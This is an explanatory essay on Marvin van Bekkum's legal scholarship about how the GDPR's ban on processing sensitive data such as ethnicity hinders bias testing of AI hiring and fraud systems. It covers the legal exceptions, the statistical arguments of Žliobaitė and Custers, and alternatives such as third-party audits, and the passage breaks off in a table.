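# Marvin van Bekkum and the debate over collecting sensitive data to test AI for discrimination

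## Van Bekkum's answer to the conflict between privacy and non-discrimination

Employers, banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, and these systems can disadvantage an ethnic or religious group without anyone intending it. The usual way to check for this is a bias test, which compares the system's data or outcomes across groups. To run one, an organisation generally has to know who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, largely forbids organisations to collect that information.

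The Dutch legal scholar Marvin van Bekkum (2026), in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the conflict with a hiring case. An employer receives thousands of application letters, half of them from people with an immigrant background. An AI system selects the fifty best based on attributes such as the applicant's school and courses, and none of the fifty are from someone with an immigrant background. If background had nothing to do with the selection, the probability of that result would be less than one in a quadrillion. There may still be a lawful explanation, but the employer clearly ought to investigate. However, the employer can't detect the disparity without knowing the ethnicity of the applicants and of those selected.

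Van Bekkum is a researcher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, where he earned degrees in law and computing science and defended his thesis in May 2026. The hiring case comes from *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper he wrote with Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor of ICT and law who also supervised the thesis. They contributed equally to the paper, which the thesis reprints as a chapter.

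### Indirect discrimination and proxies

Non-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. A programmer who makes a system reject all women discriminates directly. EU law allows direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as casting a black actor as Othello. The employer with the fifty letters did not discriminate directly, but risks indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, this occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

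An organisation is liable even if it did not intend or know that its system was discriminating, and it may have no way of seeing the effect. Van Bekkum argues that to justify the effect as "appropriate and necessary", an insurer must weigh different attributes against each other and choose the one that burdens the protected group least. It is difficult to see how an insurer could do that without knowing how each attribute affects the group.

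Removing ethnicity from the system's inputs does not solve the problem, because neutral-looking attributes can serve as proxies that predict a protected characteristic. A postal code is the standard example. If people of one ethnicity live mostly in certain districts, a system that marks down those districts also disadvantages that group. In practice, a system may combine hundreds of attributes, each harmless on its own. If an employer trains a system on past decisions by staff who favoured one group, the system may also reproduce that preference.

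*Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, a set of lecture slides (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), gives a Dutch example. The country's education agency used a system that worked with age, education or distance, attributes that "hide" ethnicity. The slides propose testing this by trying to predict people's ethnicity from the attributes, separately and in combination. If the prediction works, the attributes are proxies. But checking the prediction requires knowing people's true ethnicities. The 2023 paper relies on earlier work by Žliobaitė and Custers for this point.

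### The ban in Article 9

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing what it calls special categories of personal data, or sensitive data for short. The ban includes data "revealing" a sensitive trait, so it applies to an employer that guesses applicants' ethnicity from other information as well as to one that asks them directly.

Sensitive data and protected characteristics overlap, though not completely:

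| Characteristic | Protected by EU non-discrimination directives | Sensitive data under Article 9 GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Gender | Yes | No |
| Political opinions, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data | No | Yes |

Age and gender do not normally count as sensitive data, though they could in some circumstances if a court read "health", "biometric" or "genetic" data broadly. An employer that wants to know whether its system disadvantages women therefore only has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules. The result can be odd in insurance, where EU law protects two characteristics, ethnicity and gender. An insurer can collect gender data to test for discrimination but, in principle, cannot collect ethnicity data, because ethnicity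 is sensitive.

The drafters of such bans had discrimination in mind. In 1973 the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, advised against recording information that "might lead to unfair discrimination", and the United Nations put its 1990 provision on sensitive data under the title "principle of non-discrimination". An employer that does not know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against the applicant. For this reason van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, the Dutch version of their paper, reject the idea that privacy and equality are simply opposed. The ban protects people against discrimination by those who would misuse the data, but it also makes it harder to use the data to find discrimination.

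### Why the exceptions rarely help

Article 9 lists exceptions, which lawyers read narrowly. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius go through the five that might help an organisation test its AI system.

A job applicant's explicit consent is generally invalid, even though asking for it looks like an easy solution. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative act, which rules out opt-out schemes. Consent must also be freely given, and applicants may well fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators cooperate, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of "current or future employees".

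The authors consider whether the employer could get round this by waiting until it has filled the post and then asking the rejected applicants, who have less to fear from refusing. But the employer may find it awkward to ask people about their ethnicity, religion or sexual preferences, and if too many refuse, the sample no longer represents the applicants.

Refusals to answer can badly distort a test for discrimination. In a made-up example, 1,000 people from the majority and 1,000 from a minority apply, and the system selects 100 of the majority applicants (10%) and 50 of the minority applicants (5%). If half of the rejected minority applicants refuse to answer and everyone else cooperates, the employer counts 50 selected people among 525 minority applicants. That is a rate of 9.5%, so the system looks almost fair.

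The test also needs the ethnicity of the people who got the job, which creates a further difficulty that the paper does not raise. These people are now employees, and the Board regards an employee's consent to an employer as usually invalid. Consent may still work where the organisation has no such power over the people it asks, although they can also refuse.

The exception for legal claims covers data that someone needs to bring or defend a case. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, citing a commentary on the GDPR, argue that it applies only to concrete disputes, where somebody has filed a claim or is about to. It seems implausible that an organisation, such as an employer, could use it to collect data about thousands of people to test its system and prevent future lawsuits.

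The remaining three exceptions depend on a separate law. The one for employment and social security applies only as far as EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing. Dutch law, for instance, lets employers process health data when they need it to bring sick employees back to work, and the Dutch privacy regulator interprets even this permission strictly. The exceptions for "substantial public interest" and for research and statistics also require a basis in EU or national law. Preventing discrimination probably qualifies as a substantial public interest, but an employer cannot rely on that exception unless a legislator has provided such a basis.

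In 2023 the authors knew of no EU country with a law that allowed the use of sensitive data to test AI systems. The United Kingdom had adopted an exception for equality purposes while it was still an EU member. The EU has since enacted its own exception in the AI Act. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analyses that exception.

The claim about national law is the weakest part of the argument. A footnote in the 2023 paper mentions that Finland requires authorities, employers and education providers to assess equality in their work, but the authors did not know whether this duty was meant to cover AI. Van Bekkum also concedes that national laws may contain exceptions for specific contexts that the thesis does not account for. A survey of all the member states could therefore find a few permissions, but it would not change the general finding that an organisation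 needs one. An organisation that qualifies for an exception to Article 9 must still meet the rest of the GDPR, including the requirement of a legal ground for processing any personal data.

Other researchers take much the same view of hiring. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) states that the conditions for processing sensitive data "should in practice rarely be present in recruitment situations", and that the ban may cause problems where such data are strictly necessary to detect discriminatory effects.

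### The dispute with equality-law scholars

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that some specialists in non-discrimination law suggest data protection law does not prevent the collection of sensitive data to fight discrimination, and they name Farkas, Alidadi, Al-Zubaidi and Makkonen, whose publications date from 2016 to 2020. One of these four scholars sees a need to "myth bust" the belief that data protection law is an obstacle.

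Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius base their case on the wording of each exception and on the regulators' guidance, and they say they found no detailed argument for the opposite view. The opposing reasoning they do report relies mainly on consent, which Makkonen expected to become the most common basis for processing sensitive data. That expectation seems fair for a voluntary survey, but it fails for an employer and its applicants, for the reasons above.

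The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Several of the four were writing about equality data, meaning statistics on how protected groups fare in society, and the 2023 paper notes that Europe's statistics offices have long collected sensitive data on a large scale. The GDPR could leave room for ethnic statistics and still give a private company no way to record its applicants' ethnicity. Alidadi's place in the dispute is also unclear, because the 2023 paper cites the same two pages of Alidadi's article both for the claim that the ban can hinder the prevention of discrimination and as an example of the view that it does not.

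One piece of their evidence is weaker than they make out. In 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights suggested that it "could clarify" the matter and make explicit that organisations may collect sensitive data to combat discrimination. The authors infer that the Agency realised the draft did not allow this. But the Agency could just as well have believed that the draft already allowed it and wanted the text to say so explicitly. Their reading of Article 9 does not depend on this inference, and for private organisations it is more convincing than the opposing view, because the other side offers no exception apart from consent that an employer could use.

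### A new exception?

If the law blocks the test, legislators could change the law. The 2023 paper sets out the arguments on both sides. Those in favour of a new exception are:

- Organisations could check their own systems for discrimination, and regulators and researchers could check them too. The authors call this argument "rather strong", although researchers benefit only if organisations share their data.
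- People might trust an organisation more if they know that it tests its AI systems. The authors include this for completeness and do not find it particularly strong.

They describe the case against as containing "strong arguments" as well, without grading most of them one by one:

- Storing sensitive data makes many people uneasy, and Europe's two highest courts accept that storage alone can interfere with fundamental rights.
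- Stored data can leak, or fall prey to function creep, the later use of data for purposes other than the original one.
- Organisations could use the exception as a pretext for collecting sensitive data in bulk.
- People might trust an organisation more if they know that it does not hold such data about them. The authors consider this one weak, like its mirror image in favour.
- Methods for testing and de-biasing AI systems (finding and correcting the bias in them) are immature, so having the data does not guarantee a fairer system.

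Unlike the other arguments, the one about immature methods could stop applying over time. The authors cite interview studies from 2019 and 2021 in which practitioners said that their data on protected groups were often inaccurate and that they did not always know which groups to compare. The authors therefore thought it "questionable" whether an exception was justified at the time, but added that the case for one would grow as the methods improved. The thesis still calls the field relatively immature in 2026.

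Van Bekkum writes in his thesis that the arguments are balanced and that he therefore "could not take a strong stance for or against an exception". He also writes that public and democratic debate must decide such questions, because "scholars should not dictate policy".

These reasons are independent of each other. A scholar has nothing to recommend if the arguments really balance, whatever one thinks about the role of scholars. And if scholars ought to leave the choice to voters, they should do so even when all the arguments favor one side.

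The uncertainty seems genuine. In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a January 2023 summary of the paper, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that their opinion "kept shifting". Sometimes they agreed that an exception was a good idea, and then one of them would sleep on it and call the other to say that the risks were too high. The arguments are "balanced" only in the sense that both sides have serious ones. The paper does not show that the harms are of similar size, because it does not estimate how much discrimination the tests would uncover or how often the data would leak.

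The principle that scholars should not dictate policy is harder to reconcile with the rest of van Bekkum's work. He calls the AI Act's exception "an important step forward". He also writes that it should be clear to insurers which biases are so harmful to society that insurers may collect the sensitive data needed to correct them. This presupposes that they may do so for some biases, though he immediately hedges by saying that the legislator could at the very least offer guidance. In the English abstract of his thesis, he discusses whether lawmakers should develop rules for specific sectors, but in the Dutch summary he argues that they must.

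The Dutch version of the paper, however, concludes that caution is warranted about any exception to the ban, even one meant to prevent discrimination, because databases of sensitive data can themselves be used to discriminate. It calls for strict safeguards if legislators adopt an exception anyway.

Together, these remarks suggest that van Bekkum would defend a narrow permission tied to serious and clearly named biases, but not a broad one, though he never states this view as his own. He says openly that he has no position on whether the GDPR should have had an exception. Leaving the question open keeps the default ban in place, so the employer with the fifty letters may not run the test.

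## The argument that removing discrimination requires sensitive data

Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, argue that an organisation usually can't build a fair system without knowing people's ethnicity. If it could, Article 9 would matter less. The title says only that using sensitive data "may be necessary", but in the abstract they write that collecting it "is necessary in order to guarantee fairness of algorithms".

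### How the penalty moves to another factor

Suppose an employer trains software to recommend salaries, using its past pay records. Past managers paid members of a minority less than equally qualified colleagues. Members of the minority also have less education on average, which is a legitimate reason for a difference in pay. The employer deletes ethnicity from the records, either to be fair or because the law requires it. The minority's low wages are still in the data, and education is now the only factor that can account for them. The model therefore exaggerates how much education matters and recommends salaries that are too low for people with little education, most of whom belong to the minority.

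Žliobaitė and Custers prove this for ordinary linear regression, which picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors of the predictions. Let x be years of education, and let s be 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else. Managers actually set pay as follows, give or take some random noise:

pay = b0 + b1x + b2s

Here b2 is the ethnic penalty, a negative number. A regression on education alone estimates the value of a year of education as Cov(x, pay) / Var(x), the covariance of education and pay divided by the variance of education. Substituting the real pay rule for "pay" splits the covariance into a part due to education and a part due to ethnicity, and the estimate becomes:

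b1 + b2 · Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

If the minority has less education, Cov(x, s) is negative. Because b2 is also negative, their product is positive and education gets too much weight. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and collecting more records does not remove it. It disappears only if there was no penalty or if ethnicity and education are uncorrelated.

This constructed example, which is not from the paper, has four people. Their pay is 1000 + 100 × years of education, minus 500 for minority members. The two majority members have 12 and 14 years of education, and the two minority members have 10 and 12. The covariance between education and minority status is −0.5, and the variance of education is 2, so leaving out ethnicity raises the estimated value of a year of education by −500 × (−0.5 / 2) = 125. The fitted rule for pay is therefore −750 + 225 × years of education.

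| Person | Old wage | Model fitted without ethnicity | Model fitted with ethnicity, ethnic term then averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, 14 years | 2400 | 2400 | 2150 |
| Majority, 12 years | 2200 | 1950 | 1950 |
| Minority, 12 years | 1700 | 1950 | 1950 |
| Minority, 10 years | 1500 | 1500 | 1750 |

The model without ethnicity predicts 1500 for the person with 10 years of education, which is exactly the old discriminatory wage.

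### Taking the ethnic term out again

The remedy is to include ethnicity while fitting the model and remove it afterwards. With ethnicity included, the regression recovers the real rule, including the penalty. The employer then replaces the ethnic term with the same constant for everybody, so nobody has to state their ethnicity when the finished model sets their pay.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, discusses which constant to use. It should be zero if the majority's pay was correct and the minority was underpaid, or the full penalty if the minority's pay was correct and the majority received a bonus. Žliobaitė recommends the average of the ethnic term over the data, which is −250 in the constructed example. The rule then becomes 750 + 100 × years, so the person with 10 years gets 1750.

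Using the average keeps the total wage bill unchanged by cutting the majority's pay. The underpaid person with 10 years would have good reason to ask for a constant of zero, which gives 2000. The regression cannot show which constant is right, because it measures only the difference between the groups, not which group received the proper wage.

The formula for the base salary in the 2016 appendix mistakenly omits the average ethnic term, which would give −500 in the constructed example instead of −750. Žliobaitė's 2017 version has the correct formula. The error doesn't affect the value of a year of education, so the main argument still holds.

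### How much of the penalty survives

Leaving out ethnicity removes part of the penalty. Under the old wages, the majority earned 700 more on average, 200 because of education and 500 because of the penalty. The model without ethnicity reduces the gap to 450, so half of the penalty remains. In general, the fraction that remains is the square of the correlation between education and ethnicity.

In this kind of model, removing the sensitive variable increases the reward for education but cannot widen the average gap between the groups, so Žliobaitė goes too far in writing that removal is "likely to amplify discrimination". Žliobaitė's own example has ten people and the same pay rule. Its fitted model, 602 + 128 × education, predicts a higher wage for each of the five immigrants than they had before.

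However, more of the penalty survives as a system uses more attributes, because the surviving fraction depends on how well all of them together predict ethnicity. If a few hundred harmless-looking attributes predict it almost perfectly, nearly the whole penalty survives. The argument is therefore stronger for the systems that worry van Bekkum than for a salary model with one input.

The employer could also try to delete the proxies, but *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) warns that deleting everything correlated with a sensitive trait may leave a predictor "virtually useless", and that it may be impossible to identify all the correlated attributes in a large dataset in advance. Education, for instance, is correlated with ethnicity in the example but is also the only legitimate basis for setting pay.

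A more serious problem with the remedy is that it only works if the model contains every legitimate factor. Suppose the employer in the example never penalised anyone, but the majority members each had five more years of experience, and each year added 100 to their wages. The wages would be identical to those in the table. A regression on education and ethnicity would still show an ethnic penalty of 500, and the employer would "correct" it by taking away pay that people had earned through experience. This is omitted variable bias again, with experience as the missing variable, and it can make the result unreliable even when the employer has the sensitive data that the calculation requires.

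### Evidence from real data

Žliobaitė and Custers also refer to a salary dataset hosted by Princeton University. It is probably the dataset described in *salaries*, a page of software documentation. That dataset covers 52 professors at a small college in the American Midwest and comes from legal proceedings over discrimination against women. A dataset of that size can illustrate the method, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

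*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports a test on the much larger Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. The test compared several algorithms trained with and without the gender variable. Removing gender barely changed their accuracy or their disparate impact, which compares how often women and men receive the favourable prediction. The survey's explanation is that the algorithms reconstruct gender from other variables.

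That is plausible, but disparate impact would also stay the same if gender had little effect of its own on the predictions and the gap came from real differences in, say, occupation or working hours. The test is good evidence that deleting the variable doesn't make a system fair, but weaker evidence that the remedy of Žliobaitė and Custers would make it fair.

Amir Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, extend the argument to systems that sort people into categories, such as "hire" and "reject". In one of their invented examples, the qualified women have better grades and the qualified men have more experience. A single rule, trained mostly on men, favours experience and classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women. Separate rules for men and women classify everyone correctly. They also ran classifiers on three real problems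 and found that removing the sensitive attribute can make the results less fair. They conclude that developers have to check this for each dataset and algorithm, which is a weaker claim than that sensitive data are always necessary.

Their separate rules also differ legally from Žliobaitė and Custers's 2016 remedy, which removes ethnicity before the model decides about anyone. An employer with one rule for men and another for women uses gender in each decision, and would struggle to deny that this is direct discrimination.

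The salary and census data both concern sex or gender, which does not normally count as sensitive data, so a European employer could already run these tests on its own staff.

### Others who want the data collected

Several authors reach similar conclusions through different arguments. Lokke Moerel, a Dutch privacy lawyer, argued in 2018 that the taboo against collecting ethnic data is an obstacle to reducing discrimination. The American law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz went further in 2020. As one possible response to discrimination through proxies, they proposed legally requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected characteristics. If the law only permitted collection, firms that prefer not to know whether they discriminate could choose not to collect the data.

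*Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) also proposes using sensitive attributes to observe and control discrimination, though it accepts that leaving them out can work for conventional algorithms with a manageable amount of data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2025), a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, wants lawmakers to make it easier to use sensitive data to detect bias. It also wants them to regulate sensitive uses of data instead of sensitive categories. The need for bias tests can't justify such a broad change, because it would alter the basis of Article 9 for every purpose.

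The Future of Privacy Forum's *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* calls it a "myth" that the GDPR prohibits monitoring diversity at work. It argues that where discrimination is pervasive, employers must monitor diversity data to comply with equality law. But even with such a duty, an employer can collect sensitive data only if an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR applies, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found none that generally does.

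### Testing a system and building one

Van Bekkum agrees that providers, the parties that develop AI systems, cannot remove bias from them without sensitive data. He cites Žliobaitė and Custers for the claim that a developer must know people's ethnicity to test a system for bias, but their proof is about building a model rather than testing one.

It hardly takes a proof to show that a bias test needs sensitive data, because the test is by definition a comparison between groups. This is true whether or not the system is a linear regression, and whether or not the decisions it learned from were biased. A test is also easier to carry out than the 2016 remedy. An employer can run it on a sample of recent applicants, whereas the remedy needs the ethnicity of the people in the past records from which the model learns, and an employer that obeyed the GDPR probably never recorded it.

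The citation better fits what follows a test. In the constructed example, a tester who examines the model without ethnicity finds that its average prediction is 450 higher for the majority. Whether this is indirect discrimination depends on whether the employer can justify the difference. The tester has to analyse pay, education and ethnicity together to establish that 200 of it reflects education and 250 reflects the old penalty. This is the regression that Žliobaitė and Custers recommend. Žliobaitė argues in the 2017 paper that the protected characteristic has to stay in during training so that developers can measure how much of an inequality is justifiable.

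Van Bekkum disagrees with them about how much the data would achieve, because he doubts that having it guarantees a fair system. In his 2025 paper he writes that preventing discrimination "is not an exact science, unlike measuring bias", and that the link between a measured bias and a legal finding of discrimination is often unclear.

This is consistent with the 2016 paper, which claims that the data are necessary but not that they are sufficient. Žliobaitė also supplies evidence for van Bekkum's doubts, noting that researchers have dozens of fairness measures, some contradictory, and no consensus on which to use. Both see this as a reason for more research, but van Bekkum also sees it as a reason to hesitate before letting organisations collect the data.

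### From need to permission

A legislator could accept the proof and still refuse to allow the collection of sensitive data. The proof shows that an employer needs this data to learn a fair rule from unfair wages, but the employer does not have to learn from those wages. It could pay everyone according to a fixed scale, such as 1000 + 100 × years of education, without knowing anyone's ethnicity. A fixed rule is harder to write for hiring, because few people could give a formula for a good applicant, but an employer can hire without the system.

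The proof also doesn't account for how collection might harm the people whose data an employer would store. *Fair Enough?* (2023) treats it as an open question whether developers should record sensitive attributes solely to assess discrimination. It cites Buyl and De Bie's view that collecting them may be morally unacceptable and is very unlikely to happen because people are reluctant to share such information. If they are right about the reluctance, permitting collection might not produce much usable data. Anyone who argues that the need for the data justifies permission to collect it has to weigh these drawbacks against the discrimination that the data would help to remove, and the regression measures neither. Van Bekkum can therefore accept the need and remain neutral about an exception.

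Finally, somebody must have the ethnicity data to do the calculation, but it doesn't have to be the employer, because the coefficients are the same whoever does it. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns, for instance, have proposed that an independent third party could hold the data. Žliobaitė and Custers ask lawmakers to find "sensible ways to allow using such data", and a law could meet that request without ever letting the employer see the data.

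## The risk of misuse and ways to test without collecting the data

Opponents of collecting ethnicity data think it is dangerous for employers to have it, and most of the harms they fear could happen even if the employer has no bad intentions. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to test AI systems for discrimination while leaving the organisation with little or no sensitive data.

### What can go wrong with stored data

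An employer interferes with job applicants' rights just by recording their ethnicity. In Schwartz (2013), a case about fingerprints in passports, the EU Court of Justice held that any processing of personal data by a third party may threaten the rights to privacy and data protection. The European Court of Human Rights treats even "the mere storing" of data about private life as an interference. Van Bekkum connects these rulings to what the American law professor Ryan Calo calls subjective harm, the discomfort or fear of people who feel they have lost control over information about themselves. People can experience this harm even if nobody looks at the data.

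An interference can be lawful, however, and the Court upheld the fingerprint rules in Schwartz. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies retain data about their customers' communications, because the directive lacked precise limits. So the case law supports strict rules on storing sensitive data more than a complete ban.

Data can also leak to outsiders or curious employees, or be reused for purposes other than the original one, which is known as function creep. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that a company that has recorded people's sexual orientation can use it for personalised marketing, and that the police can demand access to whatever a company has stored. Their extreme example is the Dutch population register, which listed people's religion and ethnicity. Nazi Germany used it to find Jewish residents during its occupation of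 the Netherlands.

The register shows that an organisation's promise about how it will use data gives little protection once someone else controls the data. It is less clear how much a bias test would add to this danger, because a hostile government would get far more from a population register than from an employer's file on a few hundred applicants.

The fear that organisations would use fairness as a pretext for bulk data collection is more serious because of who would be in the databases. In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses warn that policies promoting de-biasing may lead to more data collection about "exactly those populations who may be vulnerable to surveillance".

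The arithmetic of testing supports them. Suppose a system selects 10% of majority applicants and 5% of minority applicants, and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p₁ and p₂ as the two selection rates, the number of people it needs from each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The test needs about 430 people per group, or 860 in total. If the minority makes up only 2% of applicants, a random sample has to include about 7,700 people to be equally reliable. Seeking out minority members so that they make up half of the database keeps the total at about 860.

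An employer can limit the harm by storing less data. Van Bekkum points out that a developer can often test a subsample instead of the full dataset, and that the risk of a breach grows the longer it keeps the data. A small sample is enough to find a large disparity. But by the same formula, the employer needs about 13,500 people from each group to detect a difference between selection rates of 10% and 9%.

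### Does de-biasing miss the point?

Balayn and Gürses also object to de-biasing itself. They argue that its techniques treat bias in "mere statistical terms" and ignore the varied needs of the people whom a system affects. If an agency uses an AI system to decide which students to check for fraud, a bias test can show whether it disproportionately checks one ethnic group, but not whether it should profile students at all or how it should treat those it wrongly suspects. Passing the test may even make it easier for the agency to avoid these questions.

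I think measurement need not have this effect, though — 

an organisation that cannot repair its system can stop using it, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out. Critics of the fraud checks can use the numbers too, since it is hard to show that the checks hit one group hardest without them. The objection works better against treating a passed test as the end of the matter than against running the test.

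Van Bekkum quotes this criticism only as evidence that the methods are immature, a problem that better techniques could solve. Better statistics would not satisfy Balayn and Gürses, who argue that statistics are the wrong place to look for much of the problem.

He addresses their warning about surveillance more directly, listing it among the strong arguments against an exception. In 2025, still without measuring the harms, he gave more weight to the arguments for an exception, writing that developers with sensitive data could perhaps have prevented many past AI scandals. That is plausible, but the data only helps if the developer also wants to test for discrimination.

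### The proposals of Veale and Binns

Most of these harms depend on the organisation having the data. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns, in *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017), propose three approaches for organisations that don't have it. Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* briefly summarises them.

The approach closest to an ordinary bias test uses a trusted third party, which stores the sensitive data. An employer could send the third party the system's decisions, and the third party would match them with the applicants' ethnicity and return only the results. This can detect whatever an in-house test can, and the third party can also help the employer build fairness constraints into the system.

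But the third party still has to obtain the data. If it asks the applicants, some will refuse, although they may trust it more than they trust the employer. Article 9 also applies to the third party, so it needs its own exception. The results can also reveal a person's ethnicity. Suppose the third party reports that 12 of the 50 selected applicants belong to a minority. If the employer removes one name, asks again and is told 11 of 49, it knows that the person it removed belongs to a minority. A careful third party would have to limit such queries, which would also make it harder for the employer to find out what is causing a disparity.

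Veale and Binns also suggest online platforms where organisations share what they know about fairness problems. These could be open, like Wikipedia, or have a gatekeeper such as a charity or a sectoral regulator. They need no sensitive data about individuals. A bank could learn from such a platform that a certain attribute turned out to be a proxy in another bank's system, but not whether the same is true in its own. Somebody also has to discover the problem first, usually with the help of sensitive data, and a company may not want to publish its failures.

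For cases where data on protected characteristics are hard to obtain, they propose unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without anyone specifying what to look for. The organisation uses only the data it already has. An algorithm might group similar applicants into clusters and show that the system rejects one cluster unusually often. This gives the organisation a hypothesis about who is at a disadvantage, but it does not show who the people in the cluster are. If a minority is spread evenly over the clusters, the method can miss the disadvantage.

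In *Fairness versus Privacy*, a 2024 blog post that draws on Veale and Binns, Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet consider third parties and analytical methods the most promising alternatives. But they conclude that neither removes the need for sensitive data, because researchers must have access to real data to find out whether the methods work.

Van Bekkum's own suggestions overlap with these proposals, but there is little evidence that he took them from Veale and Binns. The 2023 paper cites their article for the remark that fairness is a messy, "necessarily sociotechnical" problem, but for third parties it cites *Blind Justice* (2018) by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues. The 2025 paper cites the blog post but not the article.

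### Statistics offices, researchers and synthetic data

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that the third party could be a national statistics office, such as Statistics Netherlands, or researchers whom an independent supervisor appoints and gives access to the data. They doubt whether either arrangement is practical and affordable. Their summary of the paper mentions a third option, a regulatory sandbox, in which privacy regulators supervise how an organisation stores and uses the data. A sandbox offers less protection against a leak because the organisation may still hold the data.

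A statistics office has the advantage that it may already have the data and know how to protect them. If an employer's trade secrets are a concern, the two could use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that would let them calculate a result together without the office seeing the employer's model or the employer seeing anyone's ethnicity. Van Bekkum notes that this is complex to set up and slows down the calculation.

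However, a third party protects people against the employer better than against the state. A statistics office is a weak answer to the example of the population register, because the register was also a public database that officials kept for ordinary purposes. And if the office uses records it collected for statistics to test an employer's AI system, that is a new use of stored data, even though the purpose is good.

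In 2023 van Bekkum described a third party that would do the audit itself, so that the organisation never needed to store the data. In 2025 he also considered a third party that would share data it already had with the developer. People would not have to give their ethnicity again, but the developer would hold their data unless the third party had anonymised it.

Synthetic data could help with that. These are computer-generated records of invented people whose characteristics follow roughly the same statistical pattern as those of real people. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius were sceptical in 2023, citing research suggesting that the gain in privacy varies greatly and the loss of usefulness is hard to predict. Someone must also collect real sensitive data first, though they can delete them sooner. In 2025 van Bekkum was somewhat more open to the technique, but he repeated that developers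 need a representative sample of real data to generate synthetic records.

It is not obvious what synthetic data add to a simple bias test. They are useful only if they reproduce the real relationship between ethnicity and the system's decisions, which is what the test is meant to measure. Whoever has the real sample can calculate the selection rates directly from it and then delete it. Synthetic data make more sense for a developer that wants to keep experimenting after deleting the real data. Small minorities are a particular problem because the generator may copy their few records so closely that it reveals who they are, or make them so much like everyone else's that it hides discrimination against them.

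### Guessing people's ethnicity

An organisation could also use proxies to estimate who belongs to which group. In the earlier example, the system selects 10% of 1,000 majority applicants and 5% of 1,000 minority applicants. Suppose the employer guesses their ethnicity from their district and gets it wrong for 20% of each group. If the mistakes are unrelated to the system's decisions, the selection rate is 6% for people labelled "minority" and 9% for people labelled "majority", so the measured gap is three percentage points instead of the real five.

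The error can go the other way if the system uses the district. Suppose it selects 5% of the people from one district and 10% of everyone else, and that 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in that district. The employer measures a gap of five percentage points, but the real gap between the ethnic groups is three. To correct such errors, the employer has to know how the guesses relate to people's true ethnicity and to the decisions. Van Bekkum makes a similar point about a 2023 method that its developers claim works without sensitive data. He writes that they probably need such data to check that their proxies are correct.

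Guessing people's sensitive data from proxies may not be more private than asking for it. Papageorgiou, in *Proxy Fairness under the GDPR and the AI ACT* (2024), argues that the proxies, and not only the guesses, may count as sensitive data, and that these methods use more personal data, and more sensitive data, than asking people directly. People also have less control over a guess, since they may never learn that someone has made it. But a file of people's true ethnicities is more useful to someone who wants to discriminate, and Papageorgiou accepts that the risks of misuse are difficult to compare.

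### The Dutch student grants

Van Bekkum bases the main example in his 2025 paper on a real audit of DUO, the Dutch education agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents receive a lower grant, so some might register a false address. DUO looked for this fraud with a system based on education, age and distance from the parents' home. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit analysed the system in *Preventing Prejudice* (2024).

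Van Bekkum says the auditors lacked sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that non-discrimination law does not protect. He thinks such a test can give a first impression, but that the agency would still need sensitive data to find discriminatory effects on specific ethnic groups. This seems right, because if a system gives a high risk score to students in one type of education, a test that compares types of education will find a difference, but that only confirms how the system works and doesn't show which ethnic groups those students belong to.

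Van Bekkum says an agency could test for discrimination against migrants in general without using sensitive data. This is hard to reconcile with his hiring example, in which an employer compares people with and without an immigrant background and he treats the information the employer lacks as ethnicity. If a court also treated immigrant background as ethnicity, the ban would cover the test for migrants too.

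Public figures on ethnicity by postal code were not a solution either. They describe everyone in an area, while the audit concerned students with a grant, who may be quite different from their neighbours.

A statistics office could provide a more suitable table without giving DUO any individual's ethnicity. If the score depends only on education, age and distance, all students with the same combination of the three get the same score. The office then only has to count how many grant recipients from each ethnic group have each combination. Here is an invented example with just two combinations:

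| Combination | Minority students | Other students | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
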